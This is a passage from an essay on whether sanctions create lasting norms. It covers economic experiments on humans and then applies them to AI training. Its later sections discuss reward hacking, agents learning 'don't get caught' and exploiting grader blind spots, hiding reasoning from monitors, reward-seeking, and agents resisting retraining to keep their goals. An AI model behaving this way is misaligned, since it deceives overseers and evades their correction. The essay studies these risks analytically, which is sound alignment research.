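These fines were too small to deter a calculating player. A player gained at least 0.5 by keeping back a point, while the expected fine was 0.3 even at the highest inspection rate. Yet contributions rose from 46 to 83 per cent of what players had, and a 5 per cent chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20 per cent chance. Some players may have overestimated the risk, and others may have taken the fine as a statement of what they ought to do. Either way, the sanctions changed what people did without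 being constant or large enough to make obedience the better choice.

After the inspections ended, people from the groups with fines gave strangers 32.4 per cent in a dictator game, compared with 25.3 per cent for people from the other groups. The difference was larger, 36.8 against 25.2 per cent, when the dictator game came immediately after the group game. When another short game came in between, it was 28.1 against 25.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. The effect may wear off within minutes, but the evidence that the order mattered is weak.

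### Protecting generosity that was already there

In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) measured people's behaviour both before and after sanctions. Their main experiment involved 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich. Groups of four played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, with 20 points to spend in each game every round. In some groups, one of the games had a rule that anyone who contributed fewer than 20 points lost all their earnings from that game for the round. The other game had no such rule.

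Players obeyed the rule 99.6 per cent of the time. The rule raised contributions to the regulated game by 11.1 points and to the unregulated game by 3.4 points, about 30 per cent as much. About 78 per cent of players contributed something to the unregulated game, compared with 76 per cent where neither game had a rule, so the rule did not lead free riders to contribute. The increase came from people who would have contributed anyway and now contributed more.

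The students then played a one-shot game without any rule, first with the same partners and then with strangers. Those who had played under the rule contributed more to their old partners than students who had not. They also contributed more to strangers, but this difference could have been due to chance. In another version, each group set its own minimum contribution, which could be no higher than its least demanding member wanted. Students from these groups clearly contributed more to strangers.

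Students who never had a rule contributed less at the end than in their first game, before any rule existed, while students who had a rule contributed about the same as in theirs. The sanctions therefore seem to have protected goodwill that students brought from twenty years of ordinary life, which repeated contact with free riders would otherwise have reduced. Such a decline may also explain part of the gap in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, where one group spent 50 rounds learning to expect defection.

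Obeying a rule in one game does not always increase cooperation in a game without one. When Engl and colleagues let groups choose by majority vote between the full rule and no rule, nearly all chose the full rule and obeyed it. Contributions to the unregulated game rose by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the team could not explain why. When the required minimum started low and increased, the effect on the unregulated game grew over time, whether the group chose the minimum or the experimenters imposed it.

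### How quickly does the effect fade?

Peysakhovich and Rand discuss two earlier experiments that followed people for longer after the rules changed. Duffy and Ochs first let players stay with the same partner and then switched them to random partners. Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs instead. In both experiments, cooperation dropped sharply in the first decision after the change, then decayed somewhat further to a very low level. Stagnaro and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from an experiment by Nakashima, Halali and Halevy. Observers could reward cooperators and penalize defectors only in the first half of a game, but the extra cooperation carried over into the second half.

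The fast decay doesn't necessarily show that people failed to internalize the norm. In a repeated game, someone who still values cooperation may stop cooperating to avoid being exploited by partners who have stopped. A dictator game avoids this problem, but Peysakhovich and Rand gave theirs only once, immediately after training of a fixed length. They call for experiments that vary the length of the training and test people again later. Without such experiments, there is no good estimate of how long twenty minutes of enforced cooperation would keep people generous.

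### Values, habits and expectations

People could remain cooperative after sanctions end because they have come to value cooperation, because they are repeating a habit, or because they now expect others to cooperate. Only the first is internalization. The explanations make different predictions about someone who has to choose whether to help a passive stranger:

| What has changed | Still gives to a passive stranger? | Does careful thought weaken the effect? |
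|---|---|---|
| Values | Yes | No |
| Habit | Yes | Yes |
| Expectations of others | No | No |

Expectations did change. In a trust game, Peysakhovich and Rand's participants decided whether to give money to a partner, who would receive three times as much and could return some of it. Those used to long relationships expected to get back 48 points out of 150, while those used to short ones expected 33. But expectations cannot fully explain giving in a dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice. People might still give more to a stranger they imagine to be generous, but the online experiment makes this explanation less likely, because its recipients had not played the earlier games and those games gave participants no information about them.

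Engl and colleagues separated motives from expectations by asking each student how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. A promise to give 12 points if the others give 15 doesn't depend on how much the student expects them to give. Students who had lived under a rule promised more than students who had not, even to strangers. They also expected strangers to contribute more, so the rule affected both their willingness to cooperate and their expectations.

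It is harder to tell values from habit. Peysakhovich and Rand gave people three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and treated correct answers as a sign of a reflective thinking style. The rules people had played under strongly affected later generosity among the 65 who made at least one mistake, but had no clear effect among the 31 who made none. This points to habit, although 31 people is a small group and people who are good at puzzles may differ in other ways. Experiments that test a similar idea more directly, by making people decide quickly, have had mixed results.

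Someone who has adopted a norm should object when others break it, so willingness to punish is another clue that a norm has been adopted. In a second experiment with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand found that those used to long relationships gave up more money to punish selfishness towards a third person. They concluded that the rules had changed people's norms as well as their habits. But Stagnaro and colleagues found no direct effect of fines on later punishment. They see this as support for the habit explanation, because the fines had given people an incentive to contribute but not to punish.

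The difference in results may come from the experiments' designs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players protect themselves by refusing to cooperate with defectors, which gives them practice at punishing. In Stagnaro and colleagues' game, the central authority punished for them. If this explanation is right, people in both experiments carried over what they had practised, and the results are better evidence of habit than of values.

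But the line between the two may not be sharp. Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who learns to stand whenever an adult enters the room. After enough repetition, standing may become a reflex that the child would find hard to suppress. But the sensation of standing up has also often been paired with smiles and attention, so it may become pleasant in itself. The child would then stand because she enjoys it rather than because she expects a reward. This would be a simple route from sanction to something like internalization, and she wouldn't need to understand or endorse the rule.

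### When rewards and fines weaken motives

Sanctions can also have the opposite effect. Stagnaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett in which children rewarded for drawing later chose to draw less often than children who had not expected a reward. They also report that after Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as a service they were paying for rather than an imposition on the staff.

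Peysakhovich and Rand review other games that show the same danger. Bohnet and Baytelman found that adding punishment, communication or a fixed number of repetitions to a trust game increased trust almost entirely by changing what people expected of each other and, if anything, weakened their underlying motive to trust. Bohnet and Huck found some evidence that people trusted others less after relying on a reputation system.

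Psychologists have proposed several reasons why rules might weaken the motive to cooperate. People may resent control and react against it where it doesn't reach. Engl and colleagues also raise the possibility that a demand for strict rules signals that other people can't be trusted. But people can also learn from rules what their community considers right, which would strengthen the motive. In Engl and colleagues' experiments, the strengthening effects seem to have outweighed the weakening ones, since no version of the rule reduced average contributions to the unregulated game.

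A sanction's effect may depend on whether people see it as a price or as a judgment. Many parents treated the day-care fine as the price of being late and were happy to pay it. Losing all of one's earnings for contributing too little is hard to mistake for a fee. The gossip and ridicule common in small groups also express disapproval clearly, and nobody can pay to break the rule. If so, sanctions that express judgment would be more likely than small fines to leave a lasting norm, but none of these experiments compared the two.

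### Institutions and honesty across countries

Years under good or bad institutions might change people's norms in ways that an hour in a laboratory cannot. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, tested this with students in 23 countries. Each student rolled a die twice in private and reported the first result. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many units of money and a 6 paid nothing, so honest students would have earned 2.5 units on average. Nobody could tell whether an individual student had lied, but the researchers could measure how far a group's average exceeded 2.5.

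Students in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud tended to claim more. Bending the rules was more common than outright lying. Someone who always reported the better of the two rolls would average 3.5 units, and many claims were closer to that pattern than to claiming the maximum every time.

The researchers measured how much corruption and fraud each country had when most of the students were still children, so the students' own dishonesty cannot have caused it. This makes it more plausible that growing up among rule-breakers affects private honesty. But the students' parents could have passed on dishonest habits that also helped corrupt the institutions, or poverty could have encouraged both the dishonesty and the corruption. Stagnaro and colleagues similarly note that in all such comparisons, strong institutions may produce good norms, good norms may make strong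 institutions possible, or something else may produce both.

They looked for the same relationship within one country. In surveys of 707 and 1,705 Americans, people who had more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more in a dictator game. The correlation was only about 0.08, so confidence in these institutions accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in giving. Differences within the United States may be too small to reveal much, and confidence in the police is an imperfect measure of how often someone has faced sanctions.

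### Short experiments and long upbringings

All the participants in the carry-over experiments were already adults. The experiments may have changed which existing norms participants applied to an unfamiliar game, or how strongly, but they cannot show how people first acquire a norm. Chudek and Henrich report that generosity in economic games keeps developing until people reach their mid-twenties. An upbringing therefore involves about twenty years of correction, explanation and example, mostly from people the child loves or depends on. The experiments are a poor substitute for this because participants received points from strangers for only twenty minutes.

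The results could mislead in either direction. A habit learned over 50 rounds may disappear in another 50, while one learned over a childhood may last for decades. After many rounds in which defection was the better choice, Peysakhovich and Rand's participants still gave away nearly a tenth of their money, which they had not learned to do in the experiment. The researchers do not claim that their games erased a lifetime of experience.

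They also suggest that short-lived carry-over could be enough to explain everyday honesty. Most people return every day to workplaces, families and shops where cheating has consequences, so an effect that fades within hours would be renewed before it disappeared. This would make it much harder to learn from everyday life whether norms can survive without sanctions. A woman who returns a wallet she found on an empty street may have spent the morning in an office where colleagues would notice if she stole. Her honesty shows that people can follow a norm where nobody enforces it, but not how long they would follow it if nobody enforced it anywhere.

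Some social effects last far longer than their original cause. Peysakhovich and Rand cite Nunn and Wantchekon's finding that people whose ancestors came from parts of Africa more affected by the slave trade are still less trusting today. However, families could have taught this distrust to each new generation, and local conditions could have continued to justify it. The finding is therefore evidence that a community can preserve an attitude for centuries, but it doesn't show whether one person would keep a norm for decades with no one left to reinforce it.

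## What do these accounts predict for agents trained without lasting reputations?

A community can preserve an attitude for centuries by passing it on to each generation. An AI agent has developers instead of a community, and its norms raise three questions: whether internalization would arise from training in which nobody remembers what the agent did before, whether the agent could acquire it by imitating people who already have it, and whether it would then persist under further training that does not reward it. The answers may differ, since a language model might pick up honesty from human writing even if its later training could never have produced it, and might then lose it.

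Applying the evolutionary models compared below to AI training is an inference, because the models are not about AI. The main step is to replace survival and offspring with the score. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, much as selection makes the types with more offspring more common. The quantity *q*, the share of occasions on which a person gains by breaking a norm, then becomes the share of attempts in which breaking the norm raises the score. This includes violations that the grader misses or mistakes for good work.

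*q* is probably larger in training because a score is normally final once the episode ends, so a violation that the grader misses stays rewarded. By contrast, a Ju/'hoansi man's neighbours could discover his hidden tea years after he began hiding it and think worse of him.

### Five models applied to training

The last two columns of this table are inferences.

| Model | What keeps people to the norm | Would it arise without reputations? | Would it last? |
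|---|---|---|---|
| Gintis | Teaching that wins people back faster than they drop the norm | Yes, if developers teach it | While the teaching continues |
| Gavrilets and Richerson | Punishers inside competing groups | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Delton and colleagues | Long relationships that are easy to mistake for single meetings | No | Not if training penalizes generosity |
| Bear and Rand | Frequent consequences, and the effort of checking for exceptions | As a habit, if scores count as consequences | Until checking becomes easy |
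| Envelope game | Partners who leave anyone they see calculating | Only if overseers can see calculation | While they can see it |

In Gintis's model, a norm that reduces its followers' fitness by a fraction *s* persists when the community wins back a larger fraction, *γ*, of those who drop it. Reputation is one way to do this, and instruction could be another. If breaking a norm raised scores enough to make lapses 11 per cent more common with each round of training, instruction that corrected more than a tenth of the lapses in each round would stop them from spreading. Developers also have commercial reasons to provide this instruction, so Gintis's problem of why anyone would socialize other people's children doesn't arise.

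But in Gintis's model, children adopt a burdensome norm along with useful lessons only because they cannot easily tell the two apart. Training could separate them better. With enough scored attempts, it can strengthen a habit that raises scores and weaken a scruple that lowers them, even if the agent learned both from the same source. Gintis's model therefore gives no reason to expect a burdensome norm to survive after instruction stops.

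In Kido and Takezawa's version of Gavrilets and Richerson's model, the agents that valued the norm most were the ones that punished violators, and most of the others obeyed because of them. An agent punished only by its developer is like those others. It has nobody to punish, and ordinary training usually scores each attempt separately, so no competition between groups offsets what agents lose by acting on principle. Developers could supply the missing conditions by training agents in groups whose members punish each other's violations and share a score.

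Delton and colleagues' agents became generous to strangers because they sometimes mistook a long relationship for a single meeting. If every encounter in training is a single meeting, agents can't make that mistake, and generosity lowers their payoff each time with no later return.

The prediction of Bear and Rand's model depends on what counts as a consequence. If only later encounters count, no attempt has consequences, and the agent should defect by default. If the score counts, nearly every attempt has consequences, and the agent should follow the norm out of habit and seldom check for exceptions. When 99 per cent of attempts have consequences, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than a hundredth of the effort of following the norm. However, many language models already reason at length before they act, so checking whether an attempt is graded may take almost no extra effort.

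In the envelope game, a player keeps the envelope closed only to protect a valuable relationship, so she has no reason to do it if the relationship has no future. A developer could still act as the partner by discarding any agent it saw calculating.

These models make different predictions about artificial agents because they differ on what made people principled as humans evolved. If the cause was a long shared future, agents trained without one should not become principled. If it was persistent teaching, the lack of a lasting reputation may not matter much.

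### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, proposes a more specific mechanism in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He treats the brain as having a reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. One part of it, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to other people's feelings, so it feels good when a friend seems pleased and bad when she seems displeased. This response is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other.

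The feeling then spreads to similar situations, including those where the friend is absent and the person only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day in most people. It leads them to seek credit and avoid blame, but also to take pride in following norms when nobody is watching and to punish those who break them. A man who considers a secret theft pictures his friends' disgust and feels bad at once, because his reward function responds to thoughts that his friends cannot observe.

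Like shame, this motive involves an audience, but like guilt, it works even when nobody discovers the offence. It would explain how frequent social sanction could make people honest in private even if some offences went uncaught. But this is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the reward to small groups of brain cells in the hypothalamus, which nobody has yet identified.

He also estimates that about 99 per cent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. That may be right as a count of people who have some such motive, but we can infer little from it about how strong the motive is. Many of Gneezy's advisers, for example, lied when they stood to gain $10.

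Byrnes expects the corresponding share among future AI systems of the kind he studies to be zero. Societies would then need rules that hold even when the enforcers are looking for ways to cheat, and he thinks no society has ever had them. In Odouard and colleagues' simulations, internalizers had the greatest effect on cooperation when they were about a tenth of the population, which suggests that a share below 99 per cent might be enough. But the calculators in those simulations could not conspire or rewrite the rules, as very capable agents might.

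An imagined audience can also change. One reader of the essay reported replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character of their own choosing. They had been unhealthily selfless, and they now began to feel proud of things that benefited themselves. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that people's imagined judges might gradually become more lenient if they stopped hearing real approval and disapproval.

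### Rewarding a robot for following rules

Suppose someone secretly presses a button that rewards a robot whenever she notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn something closer to a desire for her to notice it following the rules than to the pride a person would take in following them. That desire would leave it willing to deceive her. The button has to be secret because a robot that knew about it might come to want it pressed, and eventually try to seize it.

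An earlier essay by Byrnes, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), gives the reasoning. An agent learns not to lie by sometimes lying and getting a low score, but the grader will miss some lies, and those will score well. The scores therefore sometimes contradict the rule "don't lie", but never the rule "don't lie if you would be caught". Over many attempts, training should move the agent from the first rule to the second. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it responds only to outward behaviour and its results, and he thinks almost all reward functions in use are behaviorist. Approval Reward is not, because it responds to what a person is thinking.

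A simple rule may be easier to learn than a rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that existing systems can learn exceptions, such as that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad unless they have turned blue. He accepts that simplicity could lead an agent to learn the simple rule if it never had evidence that secret violations score well.

Developers might also tempt the agent with fake opportunities to misbehave and penalize it for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later left the guards dead and the front door open, we would expect the prisoner to leave, because the punishments had taught him which escapes fail but he still wanted to get out.

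The prisoner is a weaker comparison than it seems, because he wanted to be free before any guard punished him, whereas we don't know whether the agent would form a wish to break rules at all. Byrnes argues that it would, starting from small violations that happened to score well, much as a child who enjoys climbing trees may go on to want to visit outer space. This is plausible, but it would take experiments to show how far an agent would generalize from small violations.

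Like the person with the button, parents can respond only to behavior they notice, yet many children grow up to be honest in private. On Byrnes's theory, the child's own brain supplies reward for the behavior parents miss. Heyes thinks general-purpose learning is enough, but even in her account children start out liking hugs and smiles. If she is right, developers might still need a reward that works more like a hug than like a secret button, but they may not need to reproduce anything as elaborate as Approval Reward.

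### Does dense grading teach the norm or the grader?

Reinforcement learning scores every attempt an agent makes in training, which is far more acts than any human band could watch. If near-constant sanction gave people a conscience, one might expect this denser sanction to do at least as much for an agent.

But scoring every attempt doesn't mean judging every act within it. In the usual method for training chatbots, a second model gives the chatbot's text a single score. If that model receives only the final answer, the score won't reflect a lie told or a file deleted along the way.

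More attempts also give the agent more chances to learn what the grader misses. If an agent makes a million attempts and breaks a rule in 1 per cent of them, a grader that catches 99 per cent of violations still rewards 100 violations.

How much a grader's misses matter depends on whether the agent can predict them. Suppose a violation gains 1 if the grader misses it and loses 5 if the grader catches it, and the grader would miss violations in 10 per cent of attempts. If the misses are random, each violation loses 4.4 on average, and the best policy is never to break the rule. If they all occur in one recognizable type of task, the agent can break the rule only there and gain an average of 0.1 per attempt over an agent that always obeys. Cutting the misses to 1 per cent reduces this advantage to 0.01, while making them unpredictable removes it.

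One of Byrnes's commenters similarly argues that AI assistants that help with grading need only be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. The commenter also objects that Byrnes assumes a flawless cheat but flawed graders. Byrnes concedes that such assistants might keep an equally capable agent from becoming much worse, but he still expects their occasional mistakes to teach it that getting away with things is good. The numbers above support the commenter's view if the mistakes are random, but real graders probably have recognizable blind spots.

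The agent's initial behavior also matters. If it breaks the rule in only one attempt in 10,000, the million attempts contain 100 violations, and the grader rewards about one of them. An agent that starts out mostly honest therefore gets little practice at cheating, which is a reason to expect norms learned by imitation to last longer than we would predict from the scores alone. This protection would be weaker for an agent that could work out in advance which violations would succeed. Byrnes thinks powerful agents will do this, as people do when they plan a coup.

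Even when an agent can't predict when it will go ungraded, its scores don't show why it follows a rule. An agent that values the rule would score the same as one that believes it may always be graded, and the two would act differently only when they were sure that nobody was grading them. Dense grading is therefore a poor way to find out what an agent would do after training, even though it is a good way to produce reliable obedience during training.

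*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes an agent that has learned to satisfy its grader instead of following the norm. This "reward-seeker" wants a high score in the current episode, and Redwood reports early signs of similar motivations in existing systems. Redwood also argues that some related motivations are at least as plausible, such as wanting developers to keep the agent as it is and deploy it. An agent with that motivation would have something to lose if developers later noticed a violation, so it would behave somewhat like a person protecting a reputation.

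The lack of a lasting future might also make some bad behaviour less likely. Another objection to Byrnes's argument is that scores reflect only what happens within an episode, so a long deception earns nothing if its benefits come later. Byrnes replies that people can plan well beyond anything that has rewarded them, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. He is thinking of future agents that learn and plan as people do, and it is less clear whether his reply applies to language models.

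### Reading an agent's reasoning

People cannot see one another's thoughts, but developers can often read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. This could recreate the conditions of the envelope game. If developers discarded every agent that considered whether anyone was grading it, an agent that never considered this would do better.

However, the envelope game assumes that nobody can look in secret, whereas an agent might estimate its chance of being caught without writing the estimate down. If developers penalized suspicious reasoning, they would reward agents that hid it, by the same logic as the robot and the button. Developers could avoid this by reading the reasoning without scoring it, but this would monitor the agent without training it to stop estimating its chance of being caught.

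Byrnes accepts that letting others read an agent's mind could in principle get round many arguments for pessimism, but he sets the idea aside because it has problems of its own. With Approval Reward, by contrast, the reward function itself responds to the agent's thoughts. A commenter on the scheming essay argued that an agent could fool such a function too, by producing whatever inner signs of sincerity it rewards. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that curiosity is also a reward that depends on an agent's inner state and that his pessimistic argument applies to it as well.

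Frank's problem of mimics applies here too. Facial expressions and pauses are some evidence of what people feel because people can't easily control them. Developers would need inner signs that are just as hard for an agent to control, and training against those signs might make them less reliable.

### What an agent could learn by imitation

The implications of Approval Reward for AI depend on how developers build the AI, and Byrnes considers three cases. In one, an agent gets its abilities from reinforcement learning and will have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately write it into the reward function, which nobody knows how to do. Approval Reward might also not work in a system that does not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Competition might discourage companies from trying.

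Byrnes thinks that, under the usual assumptions, an ideal utility maximizer, a theoretical agent that always chooses whatever best achieves its goals, cannot have Approval Reward at all. Such an agent would value wanting something only because the wanting helps bring that thing about. It would have no reason to be proud of wanting to be honest unless that desire improved the results.

Byrnes's last case is language models, which imitate people. Most people have Approval Reward, so he finds it unsurprising that the models act to some extent as if they had it too. Optimists find this hopeful. Pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake, fragile or unstable and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes says he does not know who is right.

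Byrnes mostly stays out of that debate because he does not expect language models to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects. In December 2026, he still held that the brain's learning algorithm is more powerful than language models (Byrnes, 2026, *My AGI safety research*). Others think AGI may already be here. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither specified a test, but the model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, in which agents have to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9 per cent when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests.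 The language-model case is therefore the most urgent in practice, but it is also where Byrnes's argument gives the least definite answer.

An agent could acquire evolved human dispositions by imitating people. Human writing includes diaries, confessions and novels about what people do when they are alone. A network that predicts such writing well has to predict that many people keep their promises in private and feel guilty when they don't. It could then behave like someone who has internalized a norm, even though it never faced gossip or exclusion.

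The same writing also describes thieves, swindlers and people who obey only when someone is watching, so imitating it does not guarantee that an agent will learn to act like the honest people. Imitation may also produce something closer to conformity than conviction. In Odouard and colleagues' simulations, internalizers among free riders became free riders. A language model continuing a text in which everyone cheats may similarly add more cheating, because that is what usually comes next.

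### Would imitated norms last?

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), also by Byrnes, is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that an AI can get impressive abilities in only two ways that work in practice. It can imitate skilled people, which usually makes it no more ruthless than they are, or it can search for whatever actions bring about the results it wants, which makes it ruthless by default. With the second method, "it's bad to lie" tends to become "it's bad to get caught lying".

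Byrnes thinks language models still get nearly all their abilities from imitation. He thinks imitation cannot take them far beyond what people already know, so developers will eventually either give them the ability to search for results or replace them with systems that can.

In reply to a commenter, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find that they have invented new sciences. Some process would have to select which new ideas the models kept, and he argues that it would have to favour ideas that achieve results, because errors would otherwise accumulate. Over the centuries, the models' knowledge would come more from that process and less from the human writing they started with, until no human influence remained.

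The commenter objected that people also invent things by pursuing results, and that social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A language model that had copied those instincts might also pursue results without being ruthless. Byrnes doubts that imitation captures how people learn over long periods, but whether a model's norms would survive that learning is a separate question.

Byrnes sees a smaller version of the same process in current training. He thinks that when a program checks a model's answers and rewards correct ones, the good behaviour the model learned from imitation gradually weakens. He links this to the lying and cheating that models trained this way have often shown.

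Whether a norm fades should depend on what the further training rewards. Training on geometry proofs neither rewards nor penalizes kindness to strangers, so it puts no steady pressure on kindness, though kindness might still weaken as a side effect of other changes. Training on programming tasks rewards dishonesty if the agent can raise its score by tampering with the tests. In terms of *q*, the pressure against a norm is proportional to how often breaking it raises the score and by how much. The same would hold for ideas in the imagined world, where a process that kept whatever worked would eliminate honesty only to the extent that dishonesty worked better.

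Human experiments are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a norm takes time to disappear even when rewards oppose it. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants still gave some money to strangers after learning to defect. An agent in training may go through far more attempts than those participants did, and it has no ordinary life to return to where honesty brings rewards.

### Would better planners need norms?

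A reader asked Byrnes why evolution gave people Approval Reward instead of making them all sociopaths. He answered that people plan poorly. An ideal planner who wanted allies for a raid would try to fit in only when this helped. Real people often fail to think of fitting in, or can't be bothered, especially when young. They do better if they want to fit in for its own sake, even though they will then sometimes do so when it doesn't help.

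Byrnes's best comparison is with pain. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know the injuries will cause trouble later. Knowing the consequences is evidently a poor substitute for an immediate feeling. Byrnes does not think this applies to AGI, because an agent that never forgot consequences or tired of working them out could get every benefit of a scruple by pretending to have one.

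Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion about early humans, and Bear and Rand's model gives it some support, since its agents exploit every exception if checking takes no effort. The argument is convincing when a norm's benefit is that it makes up for bad planning. But Frank's honest manager benefits by getting hired, and better planning does not help a manager whose employer can see that he plans to steal whenever it is safe. Even a perfect planner would do better to be principled if developers and customers could reliably tell principled agents from calculating ones, though otherwise it would do better to pretend to be principled.

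An agent might also keep a norm that it did not need. Byrnes argues that an agent that plans well will normally try to preserve its goals, because if it wants something to happen next week, it will want to keep wanting that until then. By this reasoning, an agent that already valued honesty would try to stay honest, and better planning would help it succeed. But training changes an agent regardless of its plans, unless it resists. An agent that resisted training to protect its honesty would be hard for its developers to correct if it had learned the wrong norm.

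### Reputations that belong to the maker

Language models in public use have reputations, even if each conversation starts afresh. Users compare models, and developers investigate and report misbehaviour. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI opens a window onto AI's hidden misbehavior* that OpenAI published a framework in September 2026 for disclosing when its models act against the company's intentions, along with six previously unreported incidents.

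A model's reputation is in some ways more fragile than a person's, because many copies of the model share one name. If one copy deceives a user and the story spreads, people may trust all of them less. If the damage is thousands of times larger than the gain from a violation, even a very small chance of discovery should deter an agent that decides by weighing expected gains and losses.

When a model deceives a user, the company's reputation suffers, but the copy that deceived the user usually gets no lower score for it. The company's reputation can still affect models' conduct indirectly, if the company trains the next version differently or customers move to a rival whose models are more reliable. This resembles competition between groups, with companies as the groups. It is slow because a company releases only a few versions, while training makes an enormous number of small adjustments.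 This pressure also works only on misbehaviour that someone notices, so it would favour models that hide their violations well along with models that commit none.

A maker's reputation can restrain an agent in a single conversation only if the agent cares about what happens to the company or to later versions of itself. Training in separate episodes gives it little reason to care. It might learn to care from human writing, in which employees worry about their firms and parents about their family name, but its restraint would then come from imitating people, and the reputation would only be the object of the concern it had learned.

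## How have AI agents behaved with and without reputation?

Few experiments on artificial agents vary reputation. Others vary punishment, how much the agents reason, the wording of their instructions or the text used to train them. Each of these is relevant to part of the argument, but none directly compares an agent that has a reputation to lose with an otherwise identical agent that has none.

### Agents that learn from punishment

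Before language models became the usual subjects, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated foragers that started with no norms. Some berries in their world were poisonous, but the poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble learning what had made them ill. When the berries were taboo, other agents punished anyone who ate them, which made it easier to learn to avoid them.

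The team then added a taboo against a harmless berry. Agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey taboos, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The extra rule probably helped by giving them more practice. Like the food taboos that Henrich and Muthukrishna mention, it persisted because of punishment, not because the forbidden food was harmful.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, by Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), each agent used a public record to learn to predict which behaviour its group would punish. An agent could fire a punishing beam at any other agent within range. The record listed every opportunity to fire, what the agent with the opportunity had seen, and whether it fired. Not firing counted as approval.

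The record worked like gossip, because agents learned from violations they had not witnessed. Agents also changed colour according to their recent behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over its face after a cookie has gone missing. Because a violation stayed visible for a while, these agents had something like a short-lived reputation.

The programmers also gave the agents a motive to punish whatever the group punished. Patterns of punishment that arose by chance early in training grew into norms. In two collective problems, these norms reduced free riding and left the agents better off on average, though groups did not always settle on the best norm available. The agents resemble the enforcers in Kido and Takezawa's simulations, except that the enforcers' motive evolved and the agents' was programmed. Vinitsky and colleagues' results therefore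 show the effects of such a motive but not how an agent could acquire it.

In the main results of both studies, agents could still punish one another. A test of internalization would switch off punishment after training and see whether agents kept to the taboos. The harmless berry would make the better test, since agents have a good reason to avoid the poisonous one anyway. Much would also depend on whether the agents were still learning. Agents that had stopped learning might avoid the berry indefinitely because nothing could change their behaviour, but if they were still learning, one would eventually eat it, go unpunished and become more likely to eat it again.

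Agents can learn the content of norms without any sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents and followed those rules while pursuing their own goals. Newcomers learned quickly, and the norms survived as members of the population came and went. Agents also converged on shared norms when they started with none. But the agents were built to comply with whatever rules they inferred. The researchers leave open what would motivate agents without this built-in compliance, though they suggest that such agents might comply because they had learned to expect punishment.

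### Reasoning and free riding

Language models learn about cooperation from human writing, so researchers can put them straight into economic games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether prompting a model to reason in steps or reflect on its decision changed its behavior in a public goods game. They also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary models in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and punished selfishness less. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less.

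The comparison here varied reasoning, not reputation. The ordinary models were often generous even in games with no later rounds, which suggests that imitating people can produce cooperative behaviour in an agent that has never had a reputation. But the drop in cooperation after reasoning looks more like the behaviour of Bear and Rand's dual-process cooperator than like internalization, because that cooperator defects if it finds that its choice will have no later consequences. The pattern is also clearer than in the experiments that hurried human players, which gave mixed results.

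Another possible explanation is that the reasoning models were solving the public goods game as a textbook exercise, without treating the other players as people they could let down. Developers train these models heavily on problems with a correct answer, such as those in mathematics and programming, and the textbook answer for a player who wants the most points is to contribute nothing. If this explanation is right, the models' choices in the game are weaker evidence of how they would treat a customer or a colleague.

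*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) had language models play a repeated public goods game in which they could also choose between institutions, an idea borrowed from experiments with people. Some models built up cooperation and sustained it, while others wavered, gradually stopped cooperating or stuck to a fixed strategy. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 series, had particular difficulty cooperating, while some non-reasoning models did very well.

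This is more surprising than the one-shot result, because even a calculating player has reasons to cooperate in a repeated game. Reasoning still led these models to free ride, though doing so could lower their later payoffs. Evidently, either those reasons were not enough or the models failed to see the longer-term benefit. The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026, so the results may not describe current systems.

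### Groups with reputations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave language models reputations. Their agents played the Donor Game, in which one player can give something up to provide a larger benefit to another. The recipient may never be able to return the favour because the two may not meet again, but later donors can learn how a player has behaved before deciding whether to help. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

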